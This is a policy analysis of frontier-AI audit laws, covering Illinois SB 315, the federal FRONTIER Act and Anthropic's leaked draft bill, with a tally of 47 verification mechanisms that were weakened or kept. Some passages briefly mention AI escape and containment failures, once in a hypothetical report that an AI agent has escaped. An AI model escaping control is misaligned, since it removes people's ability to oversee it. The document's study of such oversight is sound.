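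The Illinois statute requires auditors to assess only a company's compliance and internal controls, but some legal summaries describe a broader audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the requirement "safety audits of frontier AI models", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that auditors will examine the models' risks and safeguards. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators helped to assess a new model, but they don't have to use any.

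Checking the framework is still worthwhile because an auditor could catch managers who skip promised safety tests, which California has no regular way to discover. The audit's value depends on how specific the framework is. NYU Stern quotes one developer's commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could not find broken because it doesn't require the developer to do anything.

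### TechNet's objection

TechNet, the technology trade association that had also opposed audits in California, criticized the audit requirement in a Senate committee on 20 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear rules. Three other technology associations, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill. According to NYU Stern, they argued that the audit was premature because certified auditors, methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist.

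NYU Stern replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop auditors and methods, and that the law will encourage this work. It adds that auditors don't have to decide what counts as a safe model, since they only check whether a company follows its own framework.

The reply works well for specific promises. Whether staff ran 40 tasks is a question of fact, and a company that fears subjective audits can write a more precise framework. The reply works less well for the rest of the audit, where auditors must judge whether a company has "substantially" complied and whether its internal controls are good enough. Two competent auditors could disagree on both. The first audits under the Digital Services Act had this problem, and their results were hard to compare. NYU Stern suggests that the state agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would address part of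 TechNet's complaint without delaying the requirement.

### Why the audit passed in Illinois

Supporters and commentators suggest at least four possible causes. Comparing Illinois with California and New York, where audit requirements failed, helps test them.

The delay to 2028 made the audit easier to accept, but a delay is not enough by itself, since California legislators deleted an audit that would not have started until 2030. The lack of a delay may have hurt New York's original audit, which would have begun about three months after the governor's signature.

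The modest standard may also have helped Illinois's audit survive. New York's first version would have had auditors check compliance with the whole section on frontier models, including the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk. Auditors would have had to judge how much risk was too much, as TechNet feared. Illinois avoided this by having auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. But California's audit had the same limit and was still dropped.

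Public concern had grown by 2026. At the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting inspired by AI and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous a cyberweapon to release publicly. Such events could help explain why nobody in the House voted against the bill, and why Republicans co-sponsored it despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. But sponsors tend to mention alarming events when they defend a bill, and New York legislators had read the same news, yet FastDemocracy's *S 10373* shows no movement on Gounardes's audit bill after its referral to a committee in May. The comparison is imperfect, since New York already had a new frontier AI law and its legislators may have felt less urgency.

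The clearest difference from California is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, endorsed an Illinois bill that contained the audit. In California, Anthropic gave its support only after legislators had removed the audit. The trade associations opposed the audit in both states, but with the developers supporting the Illinois bill, they could no longer speak for the companies that would have to pay for the audits.

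OpenAI also supported common rules across states. In April its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" through matching laws. Edly-Allen did not file the text of SB 315 until May, so this testimony does not show support for an audit in particular. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a governance framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, it had designed to fit all three states' laws. For a company already preparing to comply, a yearly check was probably a small burden compared with the benefit of similar rules everywhere.

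The companies may also have expected the bill to pass with or without their endorsement. Leaders of both parties co-sponsored it, and Pritzker accused national politicians of being "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. Newsom had vetoed California's first bill and Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes, but Pritzker gave no public sign that he wanted a weaker text. Opponents in Illinois were therefore less able to use the threat of a veto in bargaining.

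The developers' support probably mattered most, but it may have depended on the audit's terms. A company can more easily endorse an audit of its own plan, with more than a year to prepare, than New York's original audit. That audit would have started almost immediately and tested whether the company had released an unreasonably dangerous model.

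## Audit proposals undecided in late 2026

Eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315, members of Congress released a draft federal law that would require audits of frontier AI developers and stop states from enforcing laws like SB 315. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither that draft nor its successor, the FRONTIER Act, and a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate was also undecided. The federal texts would require stricter outside checks than any state law in force, but they would prevent states from adding their own.

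### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 23 July they introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, which covers only frontier AI and has the same four co-sponsors.

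The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the federal government would license. The table compares the first text with the two checks in the second.

| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment |
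|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Auditor choice | Developer hires a licensed verifier | Developer hires any competent outside auditor; the fee may not depend on the result | Developer hires a licensed verifier |
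| Standard | Compliance with the law, and whether safeguards are adequate | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own safety framework | Whether safeguards are adequate |
| Frequency | Twice a year | Once a year | At least every six months |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Same, but the developer may restrict copying and require work on its premises | As in the June draft |
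| Publication | Reports go to a federal agency; the public gets aggregate findings | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Same, and officials can challenge redactions |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Same | Same |

The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The licensed assessment goes further because the verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that set itself easy requirements could pass the audit but fail the assessment. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so developers could no longer promise as little as they liked.

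Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a difficult standard to apply. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help cause a million deaths. If each life counts as $10 million, the expected harm is

1,000,000 × $10 million ÷ 1,000 = $10 billion

and the model passes. A second verifier who puts the chance at 1 in 300 gets about $33 billion, and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, so TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective" audits applies more strongly here than in Illinois.

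In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King defends the approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets methods change as models do. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be careful, since they can lose their licence if models they assessed turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But licensed verifiers are largely immune from lawsuits, which should make them less afraid to reach critical conclusions but leaves victims with little recourse if a verifier is careless.

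The sponsors strengthened several mechanisms between June and July. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added public access to redacted reports, and removed the three-year limit on the audit duty. They also added emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

Other mechanisms became weaker. Fewer companies would need a licensed verifier, and the bill leaves out the June draft's protection for employees and contractors who report violations. States could probably keep their own whistleblower rules, since the bill's list of subjects they may not regulate does not mention whistleblowing.

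The narrower coverage may reflect industry pressure. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". But the sponsors had their own reason to spare smaller companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying the bill targets only "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, so that start-ups can keep innovating. There is no known company request that would link the complaint to the new thresholds.

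### What the states would lose

The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this freeze could displace the state laws on frontier developers, while rules on companion chatbots would survive. The freeze and the audit duty would expire on the same day unless Congress renewed them. But the freeze would begin at once and the audits up to a year later, so states could lose three years of authority in return for about two years of audits.

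The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose their own rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. They could still protect children, enforce general consumer and civil rights laws, and set conditions on the AI they buy.

In return, state attorneys general could request developers' incident reports and the verifiers' assessments, and could sue developers that broke the federal law.

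An invented timetable shows how the exchange could leave a gap. Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 March 2027:

- On that day, states can no longer enforce their rules on these three subjects.
- By late August 2027, the Commerce Department must open a channel for incident reports and issue rules for licensing verifiers.
- On 1 January 2028, the Illinois audit would have started, but the federal law blocks it.
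- By 1 March 2028, large developers must publish their frameworks and hire an auditor.
- One year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, the largest developers must hire one.

The last step has no final deadline. If the department licenses nobody, the strictest check in the bill never begins, and the states remain barred from creating a substitute. The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows this delay is a realistic risk.

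The word "new" could reduce the gap. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its existing duties are not new. But a state can enforce only a law it already has, so the words "adopt or enforce" suggest that the bill also covers existing laws, and a court might have to decide.

### Massachusetts and the next round of state laws

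The Massachusetts Senate proposal calls for independent evaluation every four months. Both federal texts set a less frequent minimum, and Illinois requires one audit a year. Anthropic has taken a different position on the Massachusetts proposal from Google and OpenAI.

All three would benefit somewhat from a federal law that displaced the Massachusetts proposal, because they could prepare for one set of evaluations instead of a separate schedule in each state. The FRONTIER Act would probably block the proposal, since its preemption clause lists the "assessment, audit, evaluation" of developers' work on catastrophic risk. But the freeze in the June draft ends when a model is released, so Massachusetts might still have been able to require evaluations of models already on the market.

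### What OpenAI and Anthropic support

On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. Lehane did not endorse the whole bill, so OpenAI could still oppose its licensing rules, adequacy standard or daily fines.

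OpenAI had little to lose by accepting an audit in principle. It had already endorsed the Illinois audit. A federal audit that replaced the state one would save it from preparing for several different audits and would also bind its competitors.

Anthropic went further and drafted a bill, which it had been circulating in Congress when Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The draft requires outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

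The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is who may evaluate. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Notified bodies for medical devices face a similar incentive. The criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, because its yearly auditors need no licence either.

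The two texts also set different deadlines for reporting urgent findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier has 72 hours after identifying an imminent catastrophic risk to alert the commerce secretary. In Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under that draft, an evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a six-week assessment could wait more than five weeks to report it.

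The commerce secretary could not then stop the model directly, as under the FRONTIER Act. The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

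Anthropic's draft is stronger in some respects. Hashim praises its rules on company security and its coverage of containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would preempt state audit, disclosure and incident rules, but it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic called its draft bill a set of "sensible policies" based on a framework it had promoted since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill. He added that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law, and promised to revise the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough". EconoTimes' *Anthropic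 CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that in December Dario Amodei acknowledged mistakes and said that he had not read the text and that the team had exceeded its task.

Anthropic would gain uniform rules, a choice among lightly regulated evaluators and protection from sudden government orders. Hashim thinks the desire for this protection explains much of the draft, because the executive branch had already targeted the company. That is a reasonable motive for involving a court, but it does not explain why evaluators should not need a licence.

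### Audits in exchange for preemption

In both congressional proposals, legislators offer developers preemption of state law in exchange for an audit duty, and the sponsors advertise a "single, clear national standard" for developers. Anthropic's draft also combines the two, which is direct evidence that one developer wanted both.

Preemption may not be the only reason developers accept audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit, although that law does not override other states' rules. Preemption may matter more to the trade associations that opposed the Illinois audit, or to members of Congress who would otherwise vote against new regulation. The White House is another obstacle to new regulation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes it as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

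Companies do not have to disclose which clauses they want changed, or what they would accept in return, in their U.S. federal, California or Brussels lobbying reports, so these reports cannot establish whether lobbying changed a bill. Anthropic's leaked draft is better evidence because it contains exact wording and predates any revised bill. Researchers can search later versions of the bill for phrases from the draft, as LobbyPlag did with the GDPR.

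If a federal audit law displaced state rules, the states would mainly lose the ability to adopt something stricter later. For now, it would not replace strict state audits with a weak federal one. A developer that failed to hire an auditor for 90 days could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois, but up to $90 million under the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of AI developers, argues that a law displacing state rules should at least create federal rules that can evolve. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act partly meets that test because the Commerce Department could update its requirements.

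The greater danger is that the audits could weaken while the preemption traded for them continues unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could cause this by licensing too few verifiers or setting low requirements. The June draft limited this risk by making the audits and the preemption expire together. Even so, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft's freeze on state laws.

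### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a much looser pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta, the US and China did not sign.

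The Paris Call does not specify who tests a model, how often, or what happens if nobody does. Microsoft cited similar wording, the phrase "as appropriate" in the preamble of the EU's AI Act, to argue against mandatory outside testing. A company that signs the Paris Call can also support a binding audit, but its signature is not evidence that it would accept one.

### Clauses to compare in the next drafts

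LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no step after the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires. The sponsors could then introduce a new version with changes that no public vote or amendment records, so the July text is the best baseline for a draft-to-final comparison. These changes would weaken it:

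- Licensing: evaluators only register or certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft.
- Standard: the licensed verifier checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, and no longer whether the safeguards are adequate.
- Coverage: Congress raises the revenue or spending thresholds. The Commerce Department could already raise them under the July text, but could not lower them.
- Start date: the largest developers need a verifier only once several have licences. A fixed final deadline would make the bill stronger.
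- Redactions: the July text contradicts itself on the yearly audit. One clause gives officials only the redacted report, while another makes developers send them an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Deleting the second would leave federal officials with as little as those in Illinois.
- Incidents: the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, as in California. The July text covers any theft.
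- Penalties: the fine applies once per violation instead of every day.
- Preemption: Congress postpones the audits but still blocks state laws from the first day.

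## What the cases share and where they differ

Drafters weakened 26 of 47 verification mechanisms (55%) between the first public draft and the adopted text. They kept 7 and strengthened 14. The mechanisms come from nine sets of rules: REACH, the GDPR, the Medical Devices Regulation, the DSA, the AI Act's high-risk rules, its rules and Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

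| Mechanism | Dropped | Made voluntary | Narrowed | Kept | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | GDPR; California; New York | – | – | Illinois | DSA |
| Certification | – | – | – | Devices (surprise audits; expert panels) | GDPR; devices (oversight of certifiers); AI Act |
| Registration and product data | REACH (polymers) | – | REACH (1–10 tonnes; 10–100 tonnes); AI Act (exempted systems) | Devices (database); Illinois | New York |
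| Incident reporting | – | – | GDPR; California; New York | Illinois | Devices; AI Act; AI Code |
| External evaluation and research access | – | AI Act and Code (outside evaluators) | – | – | AI Act (Commission's own tests); DSA (researchers) |
| Powers of authorities | Devices (public approval) | – | GDPR (prior consultation); New York (access to safety plans) | – | REACH (authorisation; compliance checks); New York (oversight office) |
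| Companies' own assessments and records | California (shutdown capability); New York (test records) | – | REACH (safety report); GDPR (officers; impact assessments); AI Act (rights assessment); AI Code (safety report; publication); California (safety plan; internal use) | – | DSA (risk assessment) |
| Whistleblower protection | New York | – | California | Illinois | – |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 14 |

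The sixth outcome, delay, has no column because nearly all the delays came after adoption, though the Illinois audit may be an exception. The table also leaves out rules about which products or risks a law covers, and fines, which punish a failure but do not reveal it. Each audit counts once, even if several of its features changed. A mechanism that drafters added partway through counts as strengthened.

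Three American entries need careful interpretation. California's entries come from SB 53 because a single veto ended all six mechanisms in SB 1047, which gives little evidence about any one of them. New York's entries compare the original bill with the replacement law that the governor demanded. Illinois's entries start from the text the Senate passed, which the House did not change, so the state's four "kept" grades are weak evidence.

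The numbers are small, and the entries are not independent, because New York copied California's definitions and negotiators often traded one mechanism for another. Regrading three entries would make the weakened mechanisms a minority instead of a majority. The difference between places is larger. Drafters weakened 15 of 30 mechanisms in the EU, and 11 of 13 in California and New York.

### Kind by kind

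Legislators dropped three of the five audit requirements, and the other two survived with their main terms intact. If California alone had decided differently, most would have survived.

Drafters did not weaken any certification mechanism, but these mechanisms added few new requirements. Certification under the GDPR is voluntary, device makers already needed certificates, and the AI Act added outside certification only for some biometric systems. Legislators rejected the stricter alternative of having a public agency approve devices.

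Incident reporting survived in every case except the vetoed bill. The disputes were mostly about which incidents count. Three laws narrowed the requirement, so companies do not have to report some events that the first draft covered, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

Registration requirements fared well when they covered a company's identity but badly when they called for evidence. New York and Illinois both require a statement of identity and ownership. REACH lost requirements for test data, and the AI Act kept a register of exempted systems but dropped the authority's chance to object before sale.

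Authorities gained ways to look for problems, such as the REACH compliance checks and the Commission's tests of AI models, but were less successful at getting the power to stop a product in advance. Device makers avoided approval by a public authority, and under the GDPR an authority may ban a risky plan but no longer has to. External evaluation follows the same pattern. The Commission can test a model whenever it has grounds, but developers need outside testers only if they sign the Code.

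Provisions for companies' own assessments and records were weakened most often, in 10 of 11 instances. These provisions attract little attention, and drafters can cut them a line at a time.

### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) offered a reason legislators might avoid constant inspection. The US Congress seemed to make little effort to monitor federal agencies, but they argued that this was not neglect, because Congress could wait for interest groups and voters to complain. They called regular inspection a "police patrol" and reliance on complaints a "fire alarm". Fire alarms take less effort from legislators, who act only when someone reports a problem.

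The distinction can be stretched from agencies to companies. Audits and certification are patrols, while incident reports and whistleblower channels are alarms. Drafters weakened five of the ten alarms but only three of the ten patrols, the reverse of what we would expect if they simply preferred alarms. They removed all three of those patrols entirely, but kept four of the five alarms and narrowed them to cover fewer events or people.

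Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that the people who raise alarms are affected by the decision and may not be credible. Drawing on a model by Lupia and McCubbins, Bawn lists what can make them believable, such as giving something up to speak, facing a penalty for lying, or wanting the same thing as the listener. An employee who risks a career to report a skipped safety test meets the first condition. A company, by contrast, would often rather not report its own accident. Narrow whistleblower protection therefore removes one of the better alarms.

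Illinois also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. But the text exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests, so a researcher who tells the state that an AI agent has escaped cannot use such a request to read the developer's own report.

Alarms also work only if people are paying attention. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state press follow them less closely. This is a problem for California and New York, whose laws rely on alarms more than Illinois's does. California may be better placed than most states, because local reporters traced the changes to SB 53 line by line.

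### Seven possible explanations

With five audits and seven candidate explanations, something will fit by luck. It is more useful to ask where each explanation fails.

As an explanation, cost per company fits REACH best. The Commission cut the tests for low-volume chemicals after complaints about the cost of testing, while the compliance checks, which cost a company little unless the agency selects its dossier, became stricter. Cost fits SB 53 worst. By the San Francisco Public Press' count, the law covers only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which have a combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion and could have afforded an auditor.

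Companies also have reason to resist a check that can delay a sale. The best example is the AI Code's safety report, which the drafters moved to the release date after developers objected. REACH authorisation fits this pattern least, since it comes before use and still became stricter.

A law that covers few firms will draw fewer complaints. That fits the contrast between the DSA and the GDPR, but it can't explain why California and Illinois differ. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the size thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws "materially identical", yet only one of the three laws requires an audit.

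A shortage of qualified evaluators shaped the AI Code more than it shaped any other text, since a developer that searches for an evaluator and finds none may go ahead without one. Illinois legislators, by contrast, knew of the objection that auditors would be scarce and kept the audit requirement. Latham & Watkins expect few suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

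The breast implant fraud probably led to the surprise audits of medical device factories, so this case is the best evidence that scandal helps verification rules survive lobbying. The GDPR case offers the least support for that explanation, because the law lost its auditor clause despite the Snowden disclosures.

Division within the industry could explain the outcome in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a bill that the trade associations opposed. It doesn't explain the outcome of the GDPR, because companies were split over that law too and the auditor clause was still dropped. The Massachusetts proposal covered in The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* may provide another test of this explanation.

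Finally, a vague duty may survive because it gives opponents less to attack. That would explain why the DSA's audit survived, but the GDPR's auditor clause was just as vague and did not survive.

In both cases where the audit survived, the companies that would have to pay for it apparently did not fight hard against it. In Illinois two leading developers said so publicly. For the DSA this is only an inference from how much more the platforms stood to lose on advertising. Even if it is correct, the companies may have accepted the audit because of its terms, in which case their acceptance was not an independent cause of its survival.

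### When the public is not watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied who makes the rules on corporate control in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters pay little attention, managers tend to get their way because they have more lobbying capacity and legislators defer to them. Culpepper considers these advantages more important than campaign donations. The last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, states the main finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares.

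This fits the GDPR well, since fines rose after the Snowden disclosures while the clauses on auditors and officers became weaker. It also fits SB 53. A survey by the campaign group TechEquity found that 70% of Californians support strong AI laws, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but supporting strong laws doesn't mean following an audit clause through committee. The deletion happened in private, and Senator Wiener told the newspaper weeks later that he could not recall many of the details.

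Other results fit this pattern less well. Loud protests did not bring discrimination back onto the AI Code's list of mandatory risks, and the audit requirements in the DSA and Illinois passed with little public attention. Low attention gives companies an opportunity to weaken a clause, but they also need a reason to do so.

Culpepper's emphasis on capacity and deference suggests looking for evidence in technical help with wording, of the kind Anthropic gave on SB 53, which may matter more than the sums in a lobbying register. Quiet politics has probably outlasted the recent wave of populism. *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, a commentary on research from the decade after Culpepper's book, finds it "alive and well".

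### Letting companies write the plan

When legislators drop an outside check, they usually still require the company to write a plan and follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses this kind of rule, which requires companies to plan for the public goal themselves instead of prescribing a technology or setting a result they must achieve. American meat plants, for example, must list the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and record their own measurements. Government inspectors can read the records and take samples.

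Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan works best when the companies differ or their technology changes quickly, and when regulators can't easily measure the results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since models change every few months and catastrophes are too rare for regulators to measure safety by counting them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on similar grounds, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

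The difficulty is making companies carry out the parts of a plan that cost them money. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that has a plan will carry it out if

M + P > 0

where M is the company's net gain from doing so and P is the expected penalty for not doing so. Sometimes M is positive and the state need not force anyone. A Massachusetts law requires factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to act on the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects.

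The calculation may differ for an AI developer. Suppose its plan promises a month of extra tests, and the delay would cost $20 million, so M is −$20 million. If the maximum fine is $1 million and the state has a 10% chance of discovering that the company skipped the tests, P is $100,000, and the company gains by skipping them. An audit that always caught the omission would raise P to $1 million, but the company would still gain by skipping the tests. Together, the audit and the fine would deter the company only from skipping steps that cost less than $1 million, unless it also feared bad publicity, lawsuits or a higher fine next time.

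Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies that must carry out whatever they plan have an incentive to hide costly findings or avoid looking for them. Under AI laws, the easiest way for a company to do this is to write a vague framework. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators must at least be able to see how companies plan. Drafters in California and New York instead dropped the audit and narrowed access to the plans.

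Experience from pollution control gives another reason for caution. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that such strategies can bring improvements, but that these are not large or reliable enough for the strategies to be society's main approach to protecting the environment.

### Changes after adoption

Drafters dropped or narrowed mechanisms before adoption, whereas legislators mostly delayed them afterwards. Of the 47 mechanisms, legislators have postponed the medical device database and all four in the AI Act's high-risk rules. They have also removed information from the AI Act's register, but they have not yet dropped any of the 47 outright. The American laws are too new to show much about what happens after adoption.

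The contrast is clearest for certification, which survived drafting intact but ran into trouble after adoption because it depends on certifiers and technical standards that did not exist when the laws passed. Legislators extended the deadlines for older medical devices and postponed the AI rules. A shortage of organizations to check compliance therefore explains why rules are delayed after adoption better than it explains why provisions are deleted during drafting.

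Leaving details for later has a similar effect. It may help a mechanism pass, but it gives companies more texts to influence. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the AI amendments coincided with new draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A broad reading of the exemptions in those guidelines could remove more systems from the rules without another vote.

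Some mechanisms, such as the REACH compliance checks, grew stronger after adoption. The results of those checks showed that more were needed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Act amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement. The REACH example suggests that delay has a further drawback, since a check cannot produce evidence that it is needed until it has started.

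The Commission's pending proposals would also loosen the rules on breach reporting under the GDPR and on surprise audits and incident-reporting deadlines for devices. If legislators adopt them, narrowing a law after it has passed will become as common as delaying it.

### Were the first drafts workable?

A defender of these changes could say that legislators were repairing bad drafts, and some provisions did need repair, such as the GDPR's staff threshold for data protection officers and the REACH duty that fell due before the data would exist. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and argues that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gained time.

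When poor drafting is the problem, legislators can fix the flaw without removing the whole mechanism. They could have postponed the California and New York audits and limited the GDPR's auditor clause to large companies, but they deleted all three. Poor drafting is therefore a good explanation for many of the 17 mechanisms that legislators narrowed, but not for most of the 8 they removed.

The AI Act's register of exempted systems was probably workable too, since Parliament and the Council both saved it. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) may exaggerate when it says that the amendments as a whole maintain the law's main provisions.

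### Governments or companies?

In several cases, national governments are the most visible cause of weaker rules. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for AI models, the Council tried to make data protection officers optional, and Germany, the UK and Ireland sided with device makers. Governments also continue to press for changes after rules are adopted. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, which would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

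Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that Europe's deregulation was too slow while digital rights groups complained that it went too far. Industry's dissatisfaction is only weak evidence that companies don't control the results alone, because a lobby that has won half its demands still has a reason to complain.

Companies' lobbying and governments' own preferences also overlap as explanations. Ministers worry about jobs and investment, and companies supply many of the figures behind those worries. But governments also strengthened mechanisms, for example when the Council extended the DSA's audit to search engines. In the EU, the most likely explanation is that companies often succeeded by persuading governments that already had their own reasons to agree. The governor's role in California remains unknown.

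### How the choice of cases affects the count

People remember the fights over REACH, the GDPR and SB 53 partly because legislators weakened parts of these laws. Journalists and campaigners investigated those changes, which made the laws easier to study. Famous cases can therefore overstate how often legislators weaken a mechanism.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments draft 100 audit clauses and legislators weaken 20. Researchers publish work on 10 of the 20 weakened clauses but only 8 of the other 80. In the published record, 10 of 18 clauses, or 56%, were weakened, when the true figure is 20%. The 55% in the table could overstate the true share by a similar amount.

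The count is also biased in the other direction because it omits mechanisms that officials removed before publishing a draft, possibly including outside certification of hiring software. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Evidence from outside the best-known disputes is reassuring about business power in general. American Affairs describes a study by the political scientist Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position, which found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. But issues that unite American business tend to be prominent, so the study is weaker evidence about an obscure audit clause. A fairer count would follow Smith's method by listing every audit, register and reporting duty proposed over a set period, including the obscure ones, and only then checking what happened to each.
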